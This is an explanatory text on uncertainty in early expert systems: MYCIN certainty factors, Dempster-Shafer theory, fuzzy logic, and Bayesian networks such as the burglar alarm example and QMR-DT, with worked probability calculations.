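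The rules can represent Holmes's situation correctly if there is one for every combination of observations. Heckerman and Horvitz (1987), in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, write out a version with one neighbour:

| Telephone call | Newscast | Factor for burglary |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.1 |
| yes | no | 0.8 |
| no | yes | −0.01 |
| no | no | −0.05 |

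If Holmes then remembers that it is 1 April, and that the neighbour may be taking revenge for last year's prank, each of these rules splits in two. If the newscast is garbled and he has to infer from twenty yes/no clues whether there was an earthquake, he needs more than a million rules. These rules are the table of stored answers from the previous section, which grows exponentially with the number of clues.

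### Any consistent modular scheme is a form of Bayes' theorem

Shortliffe and Buchanan had defined certainty factors in terms of probabilities. A positive factor was the fraction of the way from the prior probability to 1 that the evidence moves the probability, and a negative factor was the fraction of the way to 0. Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, shows that this definition conflicts with MYCIN's formulas. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.4, and two pieces of evidence have factors of 0.7 and −0.5. If the favourable evidence comes first, the probability rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41. If the unfavourable evidence comes first, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76. MYCIN's combination formula gives a combined factor of 0.4 in either order.

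Heckerman therefore dropped the definition and kept the requirements that Shortliffe and Buchanan had set for combining factors, such as that order must not matter. He found that the likelihood ratio, the number by which evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis, meets them after a change of scale. If λ is the likelihood ratio, the factor is

1 − 1/λ when λ is at least 1, and λ − 1 when it is less.

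The certainty factors of 0.5 for Watson's call and 0.9 for Gibbons's correspond to likelihood ratios of 2 and 10. Together the calls multiply the odds of an alarm by 20, which corresponds to a certainty factor of 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. MYCIN's formula for combining rules with the same conclusion is Bayes' theorem on a different scale.

In *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates* (1986), Heckerman proves that, under a few assumptions, a belief update must be a function of the likelihood ratio. He assumes that the new belief depends only on the old belief and on one number, the update. He also assumes that a continuous, increasing function combines two updates into one, and that grouping three pieces of evidence differently does not change the result. By a theorem of the mathematician János Aczél, any such function is ordinary addition after a change of scale, so an update is the difference between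 the new and old beliefs on some scale. If the beliefs are probabilities, and conditionally independent evidence always has the same effect whatever came before it, that scale must be the logarithm of the odds, which makes the update a function of the likelihood ratio.

This result shows that the certainty-factor model assumes the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent given the hypothesis, and also given its negation. Otherwise, a rule's factor would change depending on what else the program knows. Naive Bayes assumes independence only given each hypothesis on its list. The two assumptions are the same when the list has two hypotheses, but the certainty-factor model assumes more when the list is longer.

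Heckerman and Horvitz illustrate the difference with three jars. One holds a white and a black jelly bean, another two white ones, and the third two black ones. Somebody picks a jar at random and draws beans from it, putting each one back. The draws are independent given the jar, so naive Bayes handles them perfectly. But the rule "if the bean is black, it is the mixed jar" has no single correct factor. On the first draw the factor should be 0, because the probability of a black bean is ½ for the mixed jar and averages ½ for the other two. If the first bean is white, the all-black jar is ruled out, so a black bean on the second draw proves that the jar is the mixed one and the factor should be 1. The factor changes because "not the mixed jar" covers two jars, and the earlier draws affect which of them is more likely.

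The other formulas have similar problems. Multiplying factors along a chain assumes that the two ends are independent given the middle, which is false for an earthquake and a burglary given an alarm. Heckerman's 1985 paper also notes that MYCIN ignored what the absence of a premise implies. In one of the paper's examples, loving solo backpacking is evidence against being an extrovert, and extroverts are more likely to do social work. MYCIN's rules give a factor of 0 for social work, while a probabilistic version that includes a rule for non-extroverts gives −0.2.

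The result extends to other programs of the time. PROSPECTOR, which advised on mineral exploration, used likelihood ratios openly. Heckerman and Randolph Miller, an internist who worked on INTERNIST, showed that the program's scoring scheme was also equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani wrote in *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (1992) that these methods "merely obscured" the independence assumptions they were supposed to avoid.

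Certainty factors also require experts to judge how strongly a symptom suggests a disease, but doctors find it easier to judge how often a disease produces a symptom. That frequency is fairly stable, whereas the reverse judgement changes with how common the disease and other possible causes of the symptom are.

Shortliffe himself came to accept much of this criticism. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman describe the model's theoretical and practical limits and recommend Bayesian networks, which they call belief networks, as a way around many of them.

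### A comparison on real cases

MYCIN nevertheless performed as well as specialists in its field. One reason may be that the exact numbers mattered little. When Gregory Cooper and William Clancey varied the factors in its rules, its performance did not change much. Researchers at the early workshops on uncertainty in AI argued that this was true of large systems in general, so the choice of method hardly mattered.

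Heckerman tested this claim on Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases from tissue viewed under a microscope. An early version used a method inspired by Dempster-Shafer theory, described below, and its expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani, thought it worked fairly well. The developers switched it to naive Bayes without telling him. After a few cases he asked, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

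The formal test came in the late 1980s (Heckerman, in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*). Pathfinder covered 51 diseases and more than 100 features. Heckerman drew 26 cases at random from those that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani, with no diagnosis appearing twice. A trainee pathologist recorded the features of each, and three methods computed the probabilities of the diseases from the same set of judgements by Nathwani:

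- naive Bayes
- odds-likelihood updating, which multiplies likelihood ratios for each disease separately, as the certainty-factor model does, and rescales the results to sum to 1
- "naive Dempster-Shafer", the developers' own simplified version of that theory

Nathwani rated each answer from 0 to 10 for how well it matched his beliefs, without knowing which method had produced it. He also stated how bad each misdiagnosis would be in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death). This showed how much worse it would be to follow each method than to make the best diagnosis according to his own probabilities.

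| Method | Mean rating | Agreed with the best diagnosis | Average cost of errors (micromorts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 8.52 | 17 of 24 | 831 |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 17 of 24 | 831 |
| Naive Dempster-Shafer | 0.03 | 12 of 24 | 10,587 |

The gap between the last method and the other two was equivalent to an extra 1 per cent chance of death for each patient. Heckerman suspected the gap arose mostly because the method could not count evidence against a disease. A feature that ruled out a disease left that disease's score unchanged.

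Odds-likelihood did as well as naive Bayes at picking a diagnosis, but it spread its probabilities more evenly in all but one case. Suppose three diseases are equally likely at first, and every finding has probability 0.8 under the first, 0.6 under the second and 0.2 under the third. After ten findings, naive Bayes gives the first disease a probability of 0.95, and odds-likelihood gives it 0.57. Odds-likelihood also counts each finding as evidence for the second disease, because 0.6 is more than the average of 0.8 and 0.2, and it never compares the two leading diseases directly.

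This is good evidence that the choice of method can matter, and Heckerman claimed no more than that. The study covers one expert and one field, and the difference in ratings between naive Bayes and odds-likelihood was only weakly significant (p = 0.07). Nathwani gave his judgements as probabilities of a feature given a disease, the form naive Bayes uses, because he found likelihood ratios much harder to judge. The analysis also left out two of the 26 cases. Nathwani had found their descriptions confusing, and for both cases naive Bayes and odds-likelihood gave every disease a probability of zero.

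In five of the 24 cases, Nathwani preferred the odds-likelihood answer to the naive Bayes one, apparently because naive Bayes had counted related features as separate evidence and so produced overconfident probabilities. Odds-likelihood also counted them separately, but it tended to even out the probabilities, which partly hid the error.

### Belief functions

The statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer had a different aim. They wanted to distinguish between evidence that two possibilities are equally likely and no evidence about either, which a single probability distribution cannot easily do. Suppose a patient has flu, a cold or a bacterial infection, and a test supports a viral cause with strength 0.6 without indicating which virus. In Dempster-Shafer theory, the doctor assigns a mass of 0.6 to the set {flu, cold} and the remaining 0.4 to the set of all three, to represent her ignorance.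 Her degree of belief in a virus is 0.6, but her degree of belief in flu is 0, although she has no evidence against it. With a single distribution, she would have to divide the 0.6 between flu and a cold.

This extra detail makes the size problem worse. With k possible states, 2ᵏ − 1 non-empty sets can receive mass, while a probability distribution needs only k − 1 numbers. For Pathfinder's 51 diseases, that is about 2 × 10¹⁵ masses for a single finding, compared with 50 probabilities. If the states are combinations of ten yes/no propositions, there are 1,024 states and about 10³⁰⁸ sets.

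In practice, a piece of evidence usually supports only a few sets, and people used restricted versions of the theory. One, by the computer scientist Jeffrey Barnett, allows mass only on single diseases and on the set of all of them. Grosof, in *Evidential Confirmation as Transformed Probability*, shows that a revised form of certainty factors is a special case of Dempster-Shafer belief, and that Barnett's version is equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios. Barnett's version takes little computation because it makes the same independence assumptions as that multiplication. The rule for combining evidence also assumes that sources are independent, so it again combines three reports of one interview, each with a mass of 0.8, into 0.992.

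Shenoy, Shafer and Mellouli, in *Propagation of Belief Functions*, accept that rules alone do not contain enough structure for either probabilities or certainty factors. They adapt a method Pearl devised for probabilities, which computes answers by passing results between neighbours in a tree of variables. They defend belief functions as a middle ground because they think Bayesian methods often demand more structure than anyone can supply. That is a reasonable argument for modellers who lack the numbers, but the tree, rather than the belief functions, reduces the work.

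### Fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic, which the engineer Lotfi Zadeh founded in the 1960s, deals with vague terms. A man 1.78 metres tall may be tall to degree 0.5, and no further measurement will settle whether he is tall. Heckerman and colleagues give the example of paying to draw a ball from an urn of balls of many sizes, with a prize if the ball is large. A probability distribution over precisely defined events can describe the chance of drawing a given ball, but it does not address whether that ball counts as large, which depends on what "large" means.

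In fuzzy logic, the value of a compound statement depends only on the values of its parts. In the usual version, "a and b" takes the smaller of the two values, "a or b" takes the larger, and "not a" is 1 minus the value of a. Fifty numbers are therefore enough to determine the value of every statement built from fifty propositions. This works fairly well for vague terms, since a man of borderline height can reasonably be called half tall and half not tall. It fails as a measure of uncertainty, because it would assign 0.5 to a fair coin landing both heads and tails on the same toss.

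Fuzzy logic avoids exponential growth in the number of values to specify by ignoring how propositions depend on each other. MYCIN borrowed its rule for "and" from fuzzy logic, taking the smaller of the two propositions' values. For probabilities, this rule is correct only if the less likely proposition practically never holds without the other.

Pathfinder's developers considered fuzzy methods but soon rejected them. Pathologists described some tissue as having "rare" Sternberg-Reed cells, a type of abnormal cell. One expert took "rare" to mean one to five cells in four square centimetres, and another took it to mean one to ten. Instead of using fuzzy methods, four experts agreed on exact definitions, which they found fairly easy to do.

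### What survives of certainty factors

In *Certainty-factor-like structures in Bayesian belief networks*, the computer scientist Peter Lucas argues that the critics went too far, and objects to the common view that the certainty-factor model is only of historical interest. He shows that its combination formulas reappear in Bayesian networks as standard ways of filling in a variable's probability table. One of them, the "noisy-OR", needs a single number for each cause of an effect.

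Suppose a burglary sets off an alarm with probability 0.9 and an earthquake does so with probability 0.5, each through its own mechanism, and nothing else can. If both happen, the alarm stays silent only if both mechanisms fail, which has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so it sounds with probability 0.95. This is MYCIN's formula, x + y − xy, applied to the same numbers as in the example of the two telephone calls. Multiplying factors along a chain also has a correct interpretation when the first event can cause the last only through the middle one.

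These formulas now run from causes to effects, and their results are entries in a joint distribution. The 0.95 is the probability of an alarm given a burglary and an earthquake, and conditioning on the newscast as well as the alarm correctly lowers the probability of a burglary. Lucas's defence therefore holds for the formulas, but not for locality and detachment, which allowed MYCIN to apply them from evidence to hypothesis regardless of what other information it had.

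## How does conditional independence cut the numbers and confine the effect of a new fact?

MYCIN's rules needed few numbers because the program applied each rule on the basis of its premise alone. A Bayesian network also needs few numbers, but its builder has to decide, for each variable, which others she can ignore and what she must know before ignoring them. In return, she gets a complete joint distribution. The standard example adds two neighbours, John and Mary, to the burglar alarm described earlier. Either may phone the owner at work on hearing the alarm. Booth (2026) credits the example to Judea Pearl in the course notes *Bayesian Networks*.

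### Dropping irrelevant predecessors

Take the propositions in the order burglary (B), earthquake (E), alarm (A), John calls (J), Mary calls (M). The chain rule gives

P(B, E, A, J, M) = P(B) × P(E | B) × P(A | B, E) × P(J | B, E, A) × P(M | B, E, A, J),

which needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 numbers. Now go through the factors and drop every earlier proposition that makes no difference. Burglaries do not affect earthquakes, so P(E | B) is just P(E). The alarm responds to both, so its factor stays as it is. John reacts only to the sound of the alarm, so once we know whether it sounded, a burglary or an earthquake tells us nothing more about whether he will call. The same goes for Mary, provided that she and John do not talk to each other. This leaves

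P(B, E, A, J, M) = P(B) × P(E) × P(A | B, E) × P(J | A) × P(M | A).

Course notes at the University of Miami give the usual figures:

| Variable | Parents | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | none | 0.001 |
| Earthquake | none | 0.002 |
| Alarm | burglary, earthquake | 0.95 with both, 0.94 with burglary only, 0.29 with earthquake only, 0.001 with neither |
| John calls | alarm | 0.90 if it sounds, 0.05 if not |
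| Mary calls | alarm | 0.70 if it sounds, 0.01 if not |

That makes ten numbers instead of 31. UW-Madison's lecture slides *Bayesian Networks Part 1* count 20 instead of 32 because they include the probability that each proposition is false.

To draw the network, put an arrow from each parent to its child. The arrows never form a cycle, because each one runs from an earlier variable to a later one. For any number of variables, the joint distribution is the product of the tables:

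P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

The formula assumes that each variable is conditionally independent of its other predecessors given its parents. Multiplying the variables' probabilities given their parents then gives any entry in the joint table. Booth calculates the probability that a burglary sets off the alarm, no earthquake occurs, John calls and Mary does not as 0.001 × 0.998 × 0.94 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 0.00025.

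The tables also cannot contradict each other. Any numbers between 0 and 1 will do, because each variable's probabilities of being true and false add up to 1 for every state of its parents. The products therefore also add up to 1. The doctor whose four statements about a rash fitted no distribution could not have made that mistake with these tables.

A yes/no variable with k parents needs 2ᵏ numbers. Fifty such variables with at most three parents each need at most 50 × 8 = 400 numbers, or 383 after allowing for the first three variables in the order, which have fewer than three predecessors. The joint table needs about 10¹⁵. Adding a fifty-first variable doubles the joint table but adds at most eight numbers to the network.

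### The order of the variables

How the chain rule splits up a joint probability depends on the order of the variables, as the textbook section artint.info's *Belief Networks* notes. Suppose a modeller starts with the telephone calls, which the owner observes, and works back towards the causes. Here are two ways to do it:

| Step | First order | Numbers | Second order | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
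| 1 | Mary calls | 1 | Mary calls | 1 |
| 2 | John calls, given Mary's call | 2 | John calls, given Mary's call | 2 |
| 3 | Alarm, given both calls | 4 | Earthquake, given both calls | 4 |
| 4 | Burglary, given the alarm | 2 | Burglary, given both calls and the earthquake | 8 |
| 5 | Earthquake, given the alarm and burglary | 4 | Alarm, given all the others | 16 |
| Total | | 13 | | 31 |

John's call now depends on Mary's, because her call makes it more likely that the alarm sounded. It raises the probability that he calls from 0.05 to 0.18. In the first order, the calls still don't affect the probability of a burglary once we know whether the alarm sounded, so step 4 needs few numbers. In the second order, the alarm comes last and each variable depends on all the earlier ones, so the network needs as many numbers as the joint table.

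All three networks describe the same distribution and give the same answers. The ones that need more numbers don't show some independences that still hold, and they require probabilities that hardly anyone could estimate, such as the probability of an earthquake given that Mary has called and John has not.

Laskey reports Pearl's argument that ordering variables from causes to effects generally shows more conditional independence than other orders. The burglar alarm is one example, and diagnosis is another. If one disease causes ten findings that are independent given the disease, the network needs 21 numbers with the disease first and 2,047 with the findings first. The advantage comes from branching, so a simple chain doesn't have it. In Booth's example, rain causes traffic, which makes the professor late, and the network needs five numbers in either direction.

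Pearl also speculated that people think in terms of causes because doing so makes it easier to reason correctly when context matters, but the counts above do not depend on this. The arrows in a Bayesian network do not have to be causal, although Booth's notes describe them that way. Any order of the variables gives a correct network if the modeller keeps every arrow that order requires.

### Which facts can affect which

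The arrows also determine which facts can matter to which variables. Three patterns cover every case in which two variables connect through a third, and the alarm network contains all of them:

| Pattern | Example | Alarm unknown | Alarm known to have sounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | burglary → alarm → John calls | A burglary raises the probability of his call from 0.05 to 0.85 | It is 0.90 with or without a burglary |
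| Common cause | John calls ← alarm → Mary calls | John's call raises the probability of hers from 0.012 to 0.040 | It is 0.70 whether or not he calls |
| Common effect | burglary → alarm ← earthquake | An earthquake leaves the probability of burglary at 0.001 | An earthquake lowers it from 0.374 to 0.003 |

In a chain or a common cause, observing the middle variable makes the other two independent. In a common effect, observing the middle variable makes its two causes dependent, through explaining away. Observing a consequence of the common effect has a similar result. If the owner knows only that John called, the probability of a burglary is 0.016, and news of an earthquake lowers it to 0.003, although nobody has confirmed that the alarm sounded.

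In a larger network, two variables may connect along many paths, and lecture slides from UT Austin set out the rule for combining them. A path is any sequence of arrows from one variable to the other, whichever way the arrows point. Evidence blocks a path if at least one of these holds:

- The path contains a chain or a common cause whose middle variable we have observed.
- The path contains a common effect, and we have observed neither that effect nor any of its descendants.

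If the evidence blocks every path between two variables, a condition called d-separation, the variables are conditionally independent given that evidence. This holds whatever numbers the tables contain, so a program can establish it by tracing arrows, without arithmetic.

Two variables joined by an open path can still be independent. In a network for the earlier example of two fair coins, an arrow runs from each coin to "they match", yet seeing one coin alone does not change the probability of a match. We can prove from the graph alone that a fact is irrelevant, but we need the actual probabilities to tell whether a fact on an open path matters.

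It follows that once a small set of a variable's neighbours is known, nothing else in the model changes that variable's probability. This set, called the Markov blanket, consists of the variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents. The Markov blanket of a burglary is the alarm and the earthquake, so an owner who knows about both can ignore the rest of the network when judging whether there was a burglary, even if a thousand other variables are added elsewhere. The children's other parents belong in the set because of explaining away.

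The extreme case is a variable with no arrows to or from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Nets* has a network about a murder suspect, in which his guilt affects whether the police find his weapon at the scene and whether an experienced detective has an intuition that he did it. The network also includes the price of tea in China, which can take five values. A joint table would have 40 rows and would split the evidence about the murder by the price of tea. The network needs only nine numbers, and learning the price changes none of the probabilities about the murder.

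### One update in full

Suppose John and Mary both call, and the owner doesn't know whether the alarm sounded. If it did, both call with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If it didn't, both call by mistake with probability 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. A burglary sets off the alarm with probability 0.002 × 0.95 + 0.998 × 0.94, or about 0.940, and without a burglary the alarm sounds with probability 0.002 × 0.29 + 0.998 × 0.001, or about 0.0016. Therefore

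P(burglary and both calls) = 0.001 × (0.940 × 0.63 + 0.060 × 0.0005) ≈ 0.000592,

P(no burglary and both calls) = 0.999 × (0.001578 × 0.63 + 0.998422 × 0.0005) ≈ 0.001492,

and P(burglary | both calls) = 0.000592 / (0.000592 + 0.001492) ≈ 0.284. A third of the second figure comes from days when the alarm stayed silent and both neighbours called anyway.

The owner's belief can move a long way as more facts arrive:

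| What the owner knows | Probability of a burglary |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.001 |
| John called | 0.016 |
| John and Mary called | 0.284 |
| Both called, and the radio reports an earthquake | 0.003 |
| Both called, and the alarm company confirms that the alarm sounded | 0.374 |

These beliefs are still non-monotonic, but the ten numbers in the tables stay the same. The last row includes a fact that the graph shows to be irrelevant. The probability of a burglary given the alarm alone is also 0.374, because the alarm blocks every path from the calls to the burglary. Once the owner knows that the alarm sounded, learning who telephoned does not change the probability of a burglary.

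Once the alarm is known to have sounded, the neighbours' calls don't change the probability of a burglary, though this is easy to miss even with the graph in view. Booth computes the probability of a burglary when the alarm sounded, John called and Mary did not, gets 0.374, and remarks that Mary's silence is important evidence. Her silence makes no difference there, because the factor for the calls, 0.9 × 0.3, multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator and cancels. It does matter to an owner who doesn't know whether the alarm sounded, since it lowers the probability of a burglary after John's call from 0.016 to 0.005.

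Changes to the model are local too. The UW-Madison slides put the probability of an earthquake at 0.001 instead of 0.002. A modeller who prefers that figure changes one number, and the probability of a burglary given both calls rises from 0.284 to about 0.31. If she wants to account for John's habit of playing tricks on 1 April, she adds the date as a second parent of his call. This takes three more numbers, one for the date and two for his table, and does not change the other four tables. Handling the same situation with Holmes's rules meant splitting each rule in two.

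A table entry still differs from a MYCIN rule. The 0.94 probability of an alarm, given a burglary and no earthquake, holds whatever else the owner learns about the alarm's non-descendants, the variables that cannot be reached from it by following the arrows. It no longer holds once she learns about the alarm's effects. If Mary has not called, the probability that the burglary set off the alarm falls from 0.94 to 0.83. A program has to compute the new figure from the tables because no single table contains it.

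### Repairing a failed independence

The network needs more numbers if the alarm is left out. Both calls then depend directly on the burglary and the earthquake, and Mary's call also depends on John's, because his call is evidence of whether the alarm sounded. The four remaining variables need 1 + 1 + 4 + 8 = 14 numbers, while the original five need ten.

The intermediate conditions that Charniak wanted to include in diagnostic programs work in the same way as the alarm. In his example, patients with arterial sclerosis sometimes develop lung symptoms, and a patient with one such symptom is much more likely to have another. Doctors explain this by left heart syndrome, in which blood backs up into the lungs. The disease can cause the syndrome, which causes the symptoms, so the syndrome becomes a variable between the disease and the symptoms.

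Suppose, for illustration, that 30 per cent of patients with the disease develop the syndrome, and that each lung symptom has probability 0.8 with the syndrome and 0.05 without it. A patient with the disease then has a given lung symptom with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275. Once the doctor has seen one symptom, the probability of a second rises to about 0.70, so the symptoms are dependent given the disease. If the doctor also knows that the patient has the syndrome, the probability of a second symptom is 0.8 whether or not the first is present.

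With ten lung symptoms, the joint table needs 2,047 numbers and the network with the syndrome needs 23. Without the syndrome, the network wrongly makes the symptoms independent given the disease and needs 21 numbers, so adding the syndrome takes two more. Charniak counted only one more, because he set up his probabilities from symptom to syndrome to disease. Either way, one added variable accounts for the dependence among all ten symptoms and any others the syndrome causes.

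The repair works only if the disease affects the symptoms through the syndrome alone. If the disease can also damage the lungs directly, it must be a second parent of the symptoms. If there is no natural intermediate condition, as with Charniak's second heart murmur, the modeller can draw an arrow from the first murmur to the second and add numbers for that pair only.

### Many causes of one effect

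The saving depends on each variable having few parents, because a variable's table has a row for every combination of its parents' values. A finding with ten possible causes needs 1,024 numbers, one with twenty needs more than a million, and fever has many more than twenty causes.

The noisy-OR from the previous section avoids the large table because it needs only one number for each cause. If the causes work independently and cause i produces the effect with probability qᵢ, the general formula is

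P(effect | causes present) = 1 − (1 − q₀) × (the product of 1 − qᵢ over the causes present).

The extra term q₀, called the leak, is the probability that the effect appears when none of the listed causes is present. A model with ten causes needs ten numbers, or eleven with the leak. If three diseases produce a fever with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and the leak is 0.01, a patient with all three has a fever with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 0.92.

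The textbook alarm almost fits this pattern. The formula uses the alarm's probabilities for burglary only, earthquake only and neither to predict a 0.957 probability that it sounds when both happen. The table has 0.95, so those three numbers could have replaced the four with little loss.

Like Charniak's repair, the noisy-OR needs fewer numbers because it adds variables. In *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1991) draw it as a small network. Each disease has an arrow to its own hidden variable, "this disease causes the finding", and the finding is present if any hidden variable is true. No disease has an arrow to another disease's hidden variable, which expresses the independence that makes the table short.

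### A network for internal medicine

Shwe and his colleagues at Stanford and Pittsburgh used the noisy-OR in QMR-DT, one of the largest medical models of the time. They built this Bayesian network from the knowledge base of INTERNIST-1, an internal medicine program whose successor was Quick Medical Reference (QMR). DT stands for "decision-theoretic". The network has an upper layer of diseases and a lower layer of findings, with arrows running only from diseases to findings. It allows a patient to have any number of diseases.

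The network has 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows. With the noisy-OR, it needs one probability for each disease, one for each arrow and a leak for each finding, or about 45,000 numbers. A joint table for the same 4,574 variables would need about 10¹³⁷⁷. Without the noisy-OR, each finding would need a table covering every combination of its parents. Findings have ten parents on average, so the network would need more than four million numbers.

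The numbers came from three sources:

- INTERNIST-1 already rated, from 1 to 5, how often each disease produces each finding. One of its developers, Randolph Miller, helped to translate the five ratings into probabilities of 0.025, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.985.
- Discharge records for about 192,000 hospital patients supplied the frequencies of diseases, which ran from 0.02 for asthma, angina and diabetes down to 0.00002 for the rarest.
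- The leaks came from INTERNIST-1's ratings of how strongly each finding demands an explanation. The largest was 0.153, for a fast heartbeat.

The leaks are essential here because the knowledge base covers only part of internal medicine. Without leaks, a list of diseases would have a probability of exactly 0 if the patient had a single finding that none of those diseases could cause, even if they explained all the other findings.

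Middleton, Shwe and colleagues (1991) tested the network in the second part of the same work, using 23 teaching cases from *Scientific American Medicine*. Each case had one correct diagnosis, and none of the programs had run on these cases before. The table also includes naive Bayes, which used the same figures.

| Method | Correct diagnosis ranked first | In the top 5 | In the top 20 | Average time per case |
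|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMR's own scoring | 11 | 21 | 22 | 5 to 20 seconds (range) |
| QMR-DT network | 12 | 18 | 20 | 94 minutes |
| Naive Bayes | 13 | 20 | 23 | 3 seconds |

The differences between the network and the other two methods were not statistically significant. The result shows that a probabilistic model built from an existing knowledge base could roughly match the program it came from, though it needed far more computation. The test revealed little about the network's main advantage, since none of these patients had two diseases. QMR was also at a disadvantage because it ran only once per case, while its designers meant doctors to use it interactively.

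Giving every disease the same frequency made no significant difference, perhaps because the findings outweighed the frequencies or because the original frequencies were inaccurate. Giving every finding the same tiny leak made the network significantly worse, and in five cases the correct diagnosis ranked below hundredth.

Shwe and his colleagues acknowledged cases where their independence assumptions fail. One overactive gland condition raises the level of calcium in the blood, which can cause both muscle weakness and constipation. The network leaves out calcium, so it wrongly treats the two symptoms as independent given the condition, a mistake that Charniak's repair would correct. A form of bone-marrow cancer can also cause weakness by raising calcium, so the two diseases share a mechanism, but the noisy-OR model treats their mechanisms as separate.

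The network also treats a history of smoking as an effect of heart attacks. Suppose a doctor learns that a patient with a heart attack has diabetes. The diabetes partly explains the attack, so the patient is less likely to have been a smoker. But because the arrow in QMR-DT wrongly runs from heart attack to smoking, learning about the diabetes doesn't change the probability of smoking once the heart attack is certain.

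### Independence in some contexts only

Some independences hold only for particular values of a variable. Suppose a lamp lights if the power is on, the switch is on and the bulb works. If the power is off, the state of the bulb makes no difference to the lamp, but if the power and the switch are on, the lamp lights only if the bulb works. The graph needs arrows to the lamp from all three, because leaving out the bulb's arrow, for example, would mean that the bulb never matters.

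This is context-specific independence, and a modeller can use it to replace the table's eight rows with a short series of questions. If the power is off, the probability that the lamp is lit is 0. If the power is on but the switch is off, the probability is also 0. She asks about the bulb only when both are on. That takes four entries, and a device that needs ten such conditions takes eleven instead of 1,024.

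The noisy-OR also has a context of this kind, the absence of a finding. When a finding is absent, every cause's mechanism must have failed, and these failures are independent. The absence therefore lowers the probability of each cause separately, and causes that were independent before remain so. When a finding is present, its possible causes become dependent, because confirming one makes the others less likely. In QMR-DT, therefore, only the findings that a patient has make the diseases dependent.

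### When the independence is not exact

Most distributions contain no exact independences. Two propositions are independent only if the probability of both equals the product of their separate probabilities, and a joint table filled in at random has zero chance of meeting that condition exactly. The independences that let a model use fewer numbers come from facts about the world, such as that John can learn of the burglary only through the alarm, and in practice they rarely hold exactly. Laskey remarks that we almost never believe a probability model is the truth and instead treat it as an approximation.

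The encyclopedia's murder network is an approximation of this sort, although the encyclopedia presents it as reproducing every entry of the full joint distribution. The joint table gives a probability of 0.008 that the suspect is guilty, no weapon is found and the detective has no intuition. Multiplying the network's tables gives about 0.0063, because the weapon and the intuition are not quite independent given guilt in the joint table. This changes the answers only slightly. If the police find the weapon and the detective has no intuition, the probability of guilt is 0.20 in the joint table and 0.23 in the network.

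Leaving out a strong dependence causes a larger error. Suppose Mary never hears the alarm herself and calls only to pass on what John has told her. Her call then adds nothing to his, and the correct probability of a burglary after both calls is 0.016. The network gives 0.284, which overstates the odds by a factor of about 24. Later evidence does not correct this, because each update multiplies odds that are already wrong. If a passer-by then reports a stranger running from the house, which is ten times as likely after a burglary as without one, the correct probability is 0.14, while the network gives 0.80.

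One case from the QMR-DT test shows the effect of a missing dependence. The patient had thyroid cancer and a raised level of the thyroid hormone T3, which the case's author meant the reader to attribute to her contraceptive pills. QMR-DT had no arrow from the pills to the hormone, and its knowledge base did not list thyroid cancer as a cause of the raised level. It ranked an inflammation of the thyroid first and the cancer 57th, according to the group's earlier, shorter report, *A Probabilistic Reformulation of the Quick Medical Reference System*. QMR also lacked this link but ranked the cancer second, because its scoring penalised an unexplained finding less.

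In 1993, Heckerman and Shwe, in *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults*, measured how much the assumptions matter when the probabilities stay the same. They took 20 difficult cases from the *American Journal of Medicine*, with diagnoses confirmed at autopsy, and 11 of the patients had more than one disorder. They ran each case through three models that all drew their numbers from QMR-DT:

- the noisy-OR network
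- naive Bayes
- a model that considers each disease separately, as if no other disease could account for the findings, and which is equivalent to the way certainty factors combine

The noisy-OR network agreed best with the autopsies overall, though naive Bayes did better in some patients with a single disorder. The size of the differences surprised even Heckerman and Shwe. In the first case, a patient with four disorders, the noisy-OR network gave five diseases a probability above 0.5, while naive Bayes gave none, because its probabilities must add up to 1. The third model gave 43 of the 50 leading diseases a probability above 0.5, because it counted shared findings as full evidence for each disease.

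Heckerman and Shwe compared the results by inspecting charts rather than computing a score, so the ranking of the three models is less certain than the gap between 5 and 43. The best model was also far from reliable, ranking the confirmed diagnosis 74th, 116th and 212th in three of the 20 cases. They suggested that using autopsy results as the standard may explain part of the discrepancy, since an autopsy shows what the patient had, which is not always what the earlier findings made most probable.

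## Does a compact model also give cheap answers?

A compact model can still be slow to answer questions. The QMR-DT network describes its part of internal medicine with about 45,000 numbers, but diagnosing one case with it took 94 minutes on average. A conditional probability is a ratio of two sums over the joint table, and even a compact network over n binary variables defines a joint table with 2ⁿ rows. A program can often compute these sums without going through every row, but whether it can depends on how the variables are connected.

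### Variable elimination on a chain

Suppose the probability of rain is 0.5 on the first day of a fifty-day trip. On each later day it is 0.7 if the day before was rainy and 0.2 if it was dry, and earlier days make no further difference. The network is a chain that needs 99 numbers. Finding the probability of rain on day 50 from the joint table would mean adding up 2⁴⁹ rows, about 5.6 × 10¹⁴.

It is faster to compute the probability of rain one day at a time, using only the previous day's probabilities. Rain on day 2 has probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45, and rain on day 3 has probability 0.45 × 0.7 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.425. Later values settle near 0.4. Each step takes four multiplications and two additions, counting the dry case, so the answer for day 50 takes fewer than 300 operations.

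The general method is variable elimination. The program first deletes the table rows that contradict the evidence. Then it removes the variables the question does not mention, one at a time. To remove a variable, it multiplies all the tables that contain that variable and sums the product over the variable's values, which leaves a smaller table. This gives the right answer because ab + ac = a(b + c), so the program can add first and multiply once.

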